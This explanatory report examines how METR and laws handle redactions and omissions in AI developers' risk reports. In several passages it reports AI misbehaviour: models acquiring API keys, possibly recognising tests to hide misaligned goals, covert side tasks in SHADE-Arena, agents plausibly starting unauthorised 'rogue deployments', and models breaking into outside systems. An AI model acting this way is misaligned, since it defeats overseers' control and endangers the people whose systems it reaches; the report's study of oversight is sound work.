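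METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the October report where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was complete. METR agreed that the redacted passages could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety.

The two material details concerned how capable the models were. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (the computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The other was how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material. The final version gives some details of how the models differ and mentions that METR had received the estimate. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the rest.

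The public still can't check this part of the argument, because METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. METR also had to trust Anthropic's compute estimates, which it couldn't directly verify.

The five redactions in March mattered less. Anthropic attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic withheld the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made these small corrections without reading the redacted passages.

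An opinion like this can be very useful to an outsider. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a report's redactions hide something that would change its conclusion. If METR would catch and report such a problem 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, its statement that the redactions hide nothing important should lower the reader's estimate to 2.4%. But the statement covers only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not information that Anthropic never put in the report.

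### What Anthropic left out without redacting

METR learned about several omissions by asking questions. Before the October review, it sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad behaviour. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on this reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

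Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain private. METR wanted to test them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR asked more than two dozen further questions for the March review. One concerned the environments, or tasks, that Anthropic uses to train its models by trial and error. Anthropic had scanned these for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of that 4% and found nothing to suggest that they were worse than the others. METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor because of this answer and other information about the scan. The report did not indicate that anything was missing, so a public reader had no reason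 to ask.

Another private answer concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models, but then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments, including those with reassuring results.

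Anthropic also gave METR details about the model's tendency to acquire API keys, and told METR that the tendency had no clear source. METR listed the tendency among clearly misaligned behaviours but did not publish the details. Those details would interest a bank more than most of the report, because a chatbot connected to the bank's systems may come across keys it should not use.

METR's four tests don't cover any of these omissions. METR says in the March review that it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of information from their correspondence. A reader who saw only METR's favourable opinion of the five redactions could easily assume that METR had approved everything Anthropic left out.

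Some omissions are reasonable, since a report that included every failed scan would be unreadable. Anthropic also let METR publish the 4% figure and the problem with SHADE-Arena. But each of these facts would have taken only a sentence to include, and neither seems likely to help an attacker or a competitor.

### The survey with no positive answers

A figure that looks complete can also leave out information. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that they could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic's sabotage report gave the result as "0 of 16".

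At first, three people had said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, so 31% of the employees had given a positive answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, explaining that it had contacted all five and that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The risk report alone showed unanimous agreement, but readers could have found the discrepancy by also reading the system card.

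Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. It may have been right to clear up misunderstandings, but corrections could only lower the count. If one of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to change their answers in a direct conversation, though the summaries it later received gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

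In March METR wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It corrected this two months later in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered one section of a broader report that Anthropic had published in February. By then Anthropic had told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Reading the full sabotage report had not kept METR from repeating the wrong count in March, because the mistake was in the survey records behind the report.

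Even a correct count would have been weak evidence. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same if all 15 people had put the chance at 40%. According to the survey form, the answers would be a main input to a decision about the model's risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also drew on its own experiments with software developers, which had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

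METR concluded that this section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the claim, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

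Someone who read only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would miss this, and would be similarly misled about the March review. In that review, METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible, but it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR thought the model might recognise some of the tests as tests.

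Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in the February report. The section that METR found inadequate relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey, internal tests and measurements of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Anthropic had summarised this evidence rather than blacking it out. The February report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that it exists but not what it is about. METR gave no opinion on that appendix in its review.

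### How a review changes the report it covers

An earlier version of METR's October review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final published version listed nine and three. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. Some of the final 12 issues were new, and Anthropic also dealt with problems that METR had raised in conversation or in other messages, so the drop from 23 issues to 12 does not show how many problems Anthropic fixed.

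In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the text it first received and the revised text. In the 11 February draft of the sabotage report, METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. After Anthropic revised the draft, METR found the reasoning sufficient. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR recommends that people read the earlier review. The two reviews resemble a penetration test followed by a check of the fixes.

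In its original May review, METR lists the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue. In the updated version, METR has no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. A footnote explains this, but a journalist who quoted only the updated summary would make Anthropic's February report sound better than it was at publication.

### Anthropic's power over METR's text

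Anthropic could check all these reviews before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. In October it made no changes, and METR says the process did not affect its conclusions or tone. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews, but did not. METR reworded one minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 had been trained, and made no redactions in May.

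A veto could leave the public with only the favourable reviews, but two facts make this less likely here. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so if METR had announced one and then published nothing, people would have had reason to ask why. Anthropic also let the May review appear, although in it METR found a section of Anthropic's report inadequate. This shows that Anthropic would accept fairly serious criticism, but METR agreed with its overall conclusion in every review, so nobody outside the two organisations can know whether Anthropic would have allowed a review that disagreed.

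Anthropic's current policy is better on this point. Reviewers under its formal process must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Neither reviewers nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also warns against choosing a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with it.

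METR would pass the financial part of that test more easily than the rest, because it takes no fees from developers but depends on them for continued access.

### The terms of a review covering four companies

METR negotiated different terms for a larger project in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

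METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on the veto Anthropic had held over the earlier reviews.

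The terms were weaker in another respect, because any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left, readers would have seen the same report about the same four companies. Under the earlier arrangement with Anthropic, METR could at least have announced that a review was in progress. When a company leaves silently, the public doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Companies in Dye's model benefit in the same way when investors are unsure whether any information exists.

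The companies could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participant.

| What might be missing | Does the line cover it? |
|---|---|
| Information that METR saw, a company removed, and METR considered important to its conclusions | Yes. METR would have to note it in the report |
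| Information that METR found interesting but not important | No. METR acknowledges that companies removed several such details |
| Information that a company never gave METR | No |
| Findings about a company that joined and then left | No |
| Criticism that METR itself decided not to include | No |
| Information that matters for some other decision, such as which supplier a bank should choose | No |

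METR's verdict on the redacted material is useful because METR had seen the material and the companies couldn't edit the verdict. A company could have hidden a finding that contradicted the report only if METR misjudged its importance or stayed quiet about it. However, METR describes its judgment as subjective and says it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies.

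For the same reason, METR left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful author would cut such claims, but METR may have applied this standard more strictly to criticism than to praise, since only criticism could put its access at risk. It doesn't say whether it did. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. That was probably one of the conditions for getting four competitors to take part, but it left out what a customer choosing between them would most want to know.

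METR disclosed all of this itself and stands by its conclusions. It tells readers more about its terms than most assessors do, and readers shouldn't trust it less than an assessor who says nothing about such pressures. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

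On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering events up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version, which is known partly because it had asked its own model to review the draft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model described the section it examined as candid and largely faithful. It also rated the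 missing incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned. It argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account of the incident, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

This reviewer, an AI model, had an obvious conflict of interest, which it acknowledged in its opening lines. Its criticism is somewhat more credible because it faulted Anthropic for publishing too little about evidence concerning models like itself, which a misaligned model might try to hide. The model also had wider access than METR described having in its reviews, and Anthropic asked it directly about omissions, which METR's four tests do not cover.

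Two of the model's other criticisms concerned omissions of this kind. It wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that these two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It did not say this about the redacted incident. In October 2025, Anthropic had responded to a similar request from METR by adding a summary of the missing material.

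Outsiders can't tell whether the incident would change their view of the risk. They have one AI model's opinion that it was important, but no published opinion from an independent human reviewer. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to meet legal obligations or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and it states that this list is incomplete. Any of these reasons might justify removing names or technical details. It is harder to see why they would rule out even a general description, though an unusual enough incident might be hard to describe without revealing what happened.

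Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives an outside reader's view of the whole document. He was grateful that Anthropic had volunteered so many embarrassing facts, and the document made him moderately more positive overall, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't test that assumption from the public text alone.

### Who can read the full version, and who can order a review

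The policy in force since July requires Anthropic to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. The full report also goes to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that must approve any outside reviewers. Before this policy, Anthropic had shown redacted text to an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety claims and to technical staff more broadly (Anthropic, 2025). It did the same with a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

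Having two hundred readers makes it harder to hide something important, and employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But these readers work for Anthropic, and outsiders can't see their objections or Anthropic's responses.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed a high threshold for automating AI research and the report is "significantly redacted", meaning the public version omits so much important information that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. In August Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the research threshold, so the policy did not require an outside review, however much the company had redacted.

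The second condition also covers only redactions. METR thought the evidence in the February section on automated research was inadequate, but that section could not have met the condition because it summarized unpublished evidence and had no redactions. A company could avoid meeting the condition by leaving an awkward fact out of the first draft instead of redacting it later. The rule therefore gives Anthropic a small incentive to omit such facts, though it may never have done so on purpose.

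The trust can order a public or private review of all or part of any risk report, without either condition. The Next Web and Mowshowitz note that it had not ordered one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least order one for the next report. An outside reviewer is another possible source of leaks, as METR's exposed database showed, but the trust could limit the review to the redacted incident.

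### Problems that Anthropic had not yet found

A review can also find problems the company doesn't know about. Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not worked on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models.

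Anthropic later used a model to scan the contractors' messages, and the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and the gap was still open when it published the report. It now rates the risk in February as low instead of very low. METR could not have caught the problem in its May review because the review did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

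METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, carried out in February and March, also missed an incident that neither organisation knew about at the time. According to Anthropic (2026), an early version of the model had got into a real outside system in January, the fourth such incident. Anthropic's first search for tests in which models had reached the real internet missed the transcripts that showed this. It found them in August while collecting records to share with METR, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

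## What laws require of published summaries and redactions

Anthropic wrote its own rules on redactions and can change them. Legislators have begun to set rules that developers can't change, though these differ on who may see the removed text.

California's SB 53 (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect a year later and often follows California's law word for word. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the chapter or in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

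| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
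| What the public gets about risk assessments | Summaries of the assessments and their results | The same | High-level descriptions of results and safeguards, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the public gets about outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | The same | Nothing specific |
| Permitted grounds for removing text | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
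| Must the developer describe and justify removals? | Yes, as far as the reason for the removal allows | The same | No |
| How long the developer must keep the full text | Five years | Five years | At least ten years after release, for detailed records of the tests |
| Who may demand it | The law names no one | The law names no one, but the regulator may add reporting duties | The EU's AI Office, which gets an unredacted report without asking |
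| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1 million for one violation in California and up to $300 million in the EU.

### Which risks the laws cover

Much of what the bank wants to know about its chatbot falls outside the two state laws. Both deal with "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot leak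 a few hundred customers' details would fall far below these thresholds. A developer could leave its test results for such attacks out of its public documents without breaking either law.

The bank has no duties under the New York law if it only builds on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same is true of a start-up that sells the bank a chatbot built on OpenAI's model. OpenAI would have to publish the transparency report, and could do so in a system card.

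The EU chapter covers a somewhat wider set of dangers, including large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, but it too concerns models rather than finished products. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

None of the three sets of rules requires the public summary to include the number of attempts, the margin of error or whether the safeguards were switched on during a test. Both state laws require developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could comply by saying that none were. In the EU, a developer that used no outside evaluator must explain to the AI Office why it didn't need one.

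### One redaction under each set of rules

Suppose a developer tests safeguards meant to stop its AI model from helping with biological weapons. Attackers make 300 attempts, and 12 succeed. The developer removes the 12 from its public report, citing security as the reason.

In California, the developer would still have to publish a summary of the assessment and its results, and say how far outsiders were involved. It would also have to describe what it had removed and why, perhaps with a note such as "number of successful attacks removed to protect public safety". It could make the note vaguer if a clear one would itself cause harm.

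Even that note is informative, because a count of zero would give attackers very little help, so developers have little reason to remove it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the count was zero, that 10% of developers with a zero would remove it out of habit, and that 60% of developers with some successes would remove theirs. The note should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the count was zero from 50% to about 14%, but it doesn't show whether the count was 1 or 100.

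Removing the total might not be lawful. A developer may redact only what is "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, and a bare total probably wouldn't qualify once the developer had fixed the weaknesses. But SB 53 doesn't assign any official to compare the published text with the original. The attorney general could sue, and would presumably see the full text during the lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect an improper redaction.

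That reason could come from an employee. If staff who assess or manage critical safety risks tell the attorney general about a violation, SB 53 bars the developer from punishing them. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer could face a penalty if it removed the 12 and wrote that no attack had succeeded. If it called its safeguards "strong", it could probably argue that it did so in good faith.

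From January 2027, New York readers would get the same note and summary. But New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, may add publication requirements. It could make every developer publish the number of attempts and successes, which would make the redaction harder to defend.

In the EU, the public might learn only that the developer had tested its safeguards and found the risk acceptable. The developer publishes a summary "with removals" and does not have to mark or explain what it removed, so readers could not tell that anyone had counted the successful attacks. If the model qualified as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, the developer might not have to publish a summary at all.

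The AI Office, however, would learn of the 12 successes. The developer must send the office all the relevant test results, an account of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The developer may redact this report only where national security law requires it. An official could therefore notice that all 12 successes came from the same trick, which a Californian reader could not.

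The developer must also send the AI Office any available reports by outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A non-disclosure agreement might therefore keep an evaluator's report from the regulator, even though the developer must hand over the results.

All of these rules share a weakness with METR's voluntary tests of Anthropic's redactions: a developer that never writes the 12 into its summary has redacted nothing. In California and New York, it then doesn't have to give readers a note, and the only question is whether the summary is adequate, a term that neither law defines.

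### What has happened since the rules took effect

Outsiders have little official information about how the rules are working. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The same exemption covers the summaries that large developers send the office, normally every three months, about risks from using their own models internally. The office's first annual report, due from 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. New York's equivalent is due a year later. In the EU, the Commission could not begin enforcing the rules until 2 August 2026.

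Penalties under SB 53 require a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In September 2026 he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The remark shows interest but is not an accusation that either company has broken the law.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's August risk report were both published while SB 53 was in force, and both are detailed. The law explains little of that detail, since according to its preamble the major developers were already publishing their safety frameworks voluntarily. It may matter more for a developer that would rather stop publishing. A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own published framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less, as with SOC 2 reports.

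Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The text of the law suggests why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but not if the developer had set up a test to draw out that behaviour. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

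*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more positive and calls SB 53 a critical first step. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and recommends that California strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. A few of the report's many contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports.

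Sending full reports to a regulator helps only if someone there has time to read them. When the EU published its code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, warning that its staff were excellent but too few.

### Laws that require an outside audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Its report must explain each way the developer has departed from the law and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary within 30 days of receiving the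 report. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

An auditor could check the developer's public documents against its private records, which no official in California is assigned to do. However, the audit would check only compliance, without testing the model afresh. A developer with an undemanding framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report. The developer also hires the auditor, the same arrangement under which auditors in Gujarat passed many polluting factories. Readers will see a redacted version of the audit report, even though part of the report is about redactions.

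New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, required a yearly audit with a public summary and made developers keep unredacted safety protocols available to two state offices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text contains neither requirement. The amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

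California may now go further than Illinois. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a December proposal, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator want "speed limits" on AI development.

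### Whether federal law will displace these rules

Congress could override all the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal them. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its act despite strong opposition from his administration. In November 2026, Ziosi still described the federal government as grappling with the questions California had tried to answer.

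California, New York and Illinois may set a national standard in the meantime. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a developer is unlikely to write a less informative system card for the other 47.

### The argument over mandatory outside testing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would go well beyond any of these laws. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation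 that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

Cost is the most obvious way this could happen. Suppose that audits and resident evaluators cost a developer $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company just past the $500 million threshold, but only 0.05% for one with $10 billion. A rule that the largest developers barely notice could therefore hold back their closest challengers. Existing laws limit this effect by exempting smaller companies from the main duties, and New York and Illinois charge only large developers for the cost of running their schemes. The objection is stronger if a law covers smaller companies too, as the Assure Act might.

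A more practical concern is secrecy, because evaluators who work inside a laboratory would see training methods and unfixed weaknesses, and each is another person who could leak something or fall for a deceptive message. The argument for letting them in is that nobody else can tell whether a redaction hides something important. Having them read the records on the developer's premises would also create less risk than keeping copies elsewhere.

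The effect on competition is harder to predict. A compulsory wait would most affect the company with the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic, and rivals in countries without such a rule could use the time to catch up. It might also preserve the current ranking of American companies. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. They may have done so because they know how dangerous the technology is, or because their companies are best placed to comply with the rules.

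Some supporters of regulation would require only disclosure for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into law, since the test could be obsolete within a year, but a weaker one against requiring someone independent to read the full results of whichever tests the developer used.

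The charge of regulatory capture would be strongest against a law that let the largest developers choose their own evaluators and help write the standards. It would be much weaker if a public body appointed the evaluators and those evaluators could publish findings the developer disliked.

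## What a summary must contain for a reader to judge it

Even if a public body appoints the evaluators, most people will read only a summary of their work. The table compares the four kinds of document on the three kinds of harm, and then on the facts a reader needs to interpret a result.

| | SOC 2 report | Penetration-test letter | Bug bounty disclosure | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm through data or infrastructure | Main subject | Main subject | Common subject, one flaw at a time | Very little |
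| Harm through manipulation or misuse of the model | Rarely covered | Only if the client asked for it | Depends on the rules, which often exclude jailbreaks | Covered, for the model on its own |
| Harm through the model's own behaviour | Not covered | Rarely covered | Rarely covered | Covered, often at length |
| Scope | In the full report, but not in a badge | Systems named, exclusions often missing | Set out in public rules | The developer's choice of tests |
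| Effort | Tests listed in Type 2, hours not given | Dates, seldom hours | Usually unknown | Attempts given for some tests |
| Results | Each test and exception, in Type 2 only | One general statement | Full detail on one flaw | Scores, often without the test conditions |
| Who controls publication | The company | The company | Usually the company | The developer |
| Shelf life | One date, or a period already over | Until the system changes | Until the fix | Until the model or its safeguards change |

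The bank can cover all three kinds of harm by combining a SOC 2 report with a system card. But the SOC 2 report may describe the start-up that sells the chatbot, and the system card may describe the model underneath it. Quite possibly, no assessor has tried to attack the finished product.

### Grading how much an audit can establish

An auditor can be right about the system they examined and still give readers the wrong idea of a company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the company's safest product while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. The company may change the settings after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat is given tools and a long task. The public product may be secure while the systems that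 train and store the models are not.

One proposal would give every audit one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how many of these errors the auditor has ruled out.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal information about it | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
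| 2: moderate | Months at least | More of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems in anything they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Every model, the training data, any decision and any relevant employee | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

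The level measures the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could reach level 3 and still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

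Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest level 1 audits, in which auditors take a company's statements largely at face value. Printing the level beside METR's favourable opinion would have made this limit obvious to a reader who skipped the details. It would not have given the reader a likelihood ratio, because Brundage and colleagues don't estimate how often an unsafe system would pass at each level.

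They also want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and specify which changes count as material. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Slow-changing areas such as governance might need a review once or twice a year, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger one immediately. Automated monitoring would track day-to-day changes.

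Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and there is no consensus yet. If every edit to a chatbot's instructions voided its certificate, the certificate would almost never be valid. But if only a new model voided it, a company could let the chatbot send email and still keep the certificate.

### A checklist for reporting tests

A grade shows how much an auditor could examine, but a reader also needs to know how each test worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test concerns, how the testers built and graded the test, how they got the best performance from the model, the model's scores, a comparison, such as with human performance, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns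 one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28.

One criterion is that developers state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues use a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. They therefore treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, but a score above 60% as only minor evidence that it has them. A reader given only a score of 65% can't tell which conclusion it supports.

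All the information must be in one document. Readers of Anthropic's sabotage report, for example, had to read the system card to learn that some of the surveyed staff had changed their answers. A developer can still withhold a dangerous detail without losing points if it gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement about it.

STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a frank account of a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

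In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped write, to reports on three models from spring 2025. These reports were among the most detailed available, and the developers had published them before STREAM existed.

| Model | Most criteria at least partly met for any one test |
|---|---|
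| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, but 8 of 22 for another |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three developers. No developer gave an example question, full details of how it drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion.

Some of the omissions could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version in which each question had one correct answer. When the test's designers required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found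 that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

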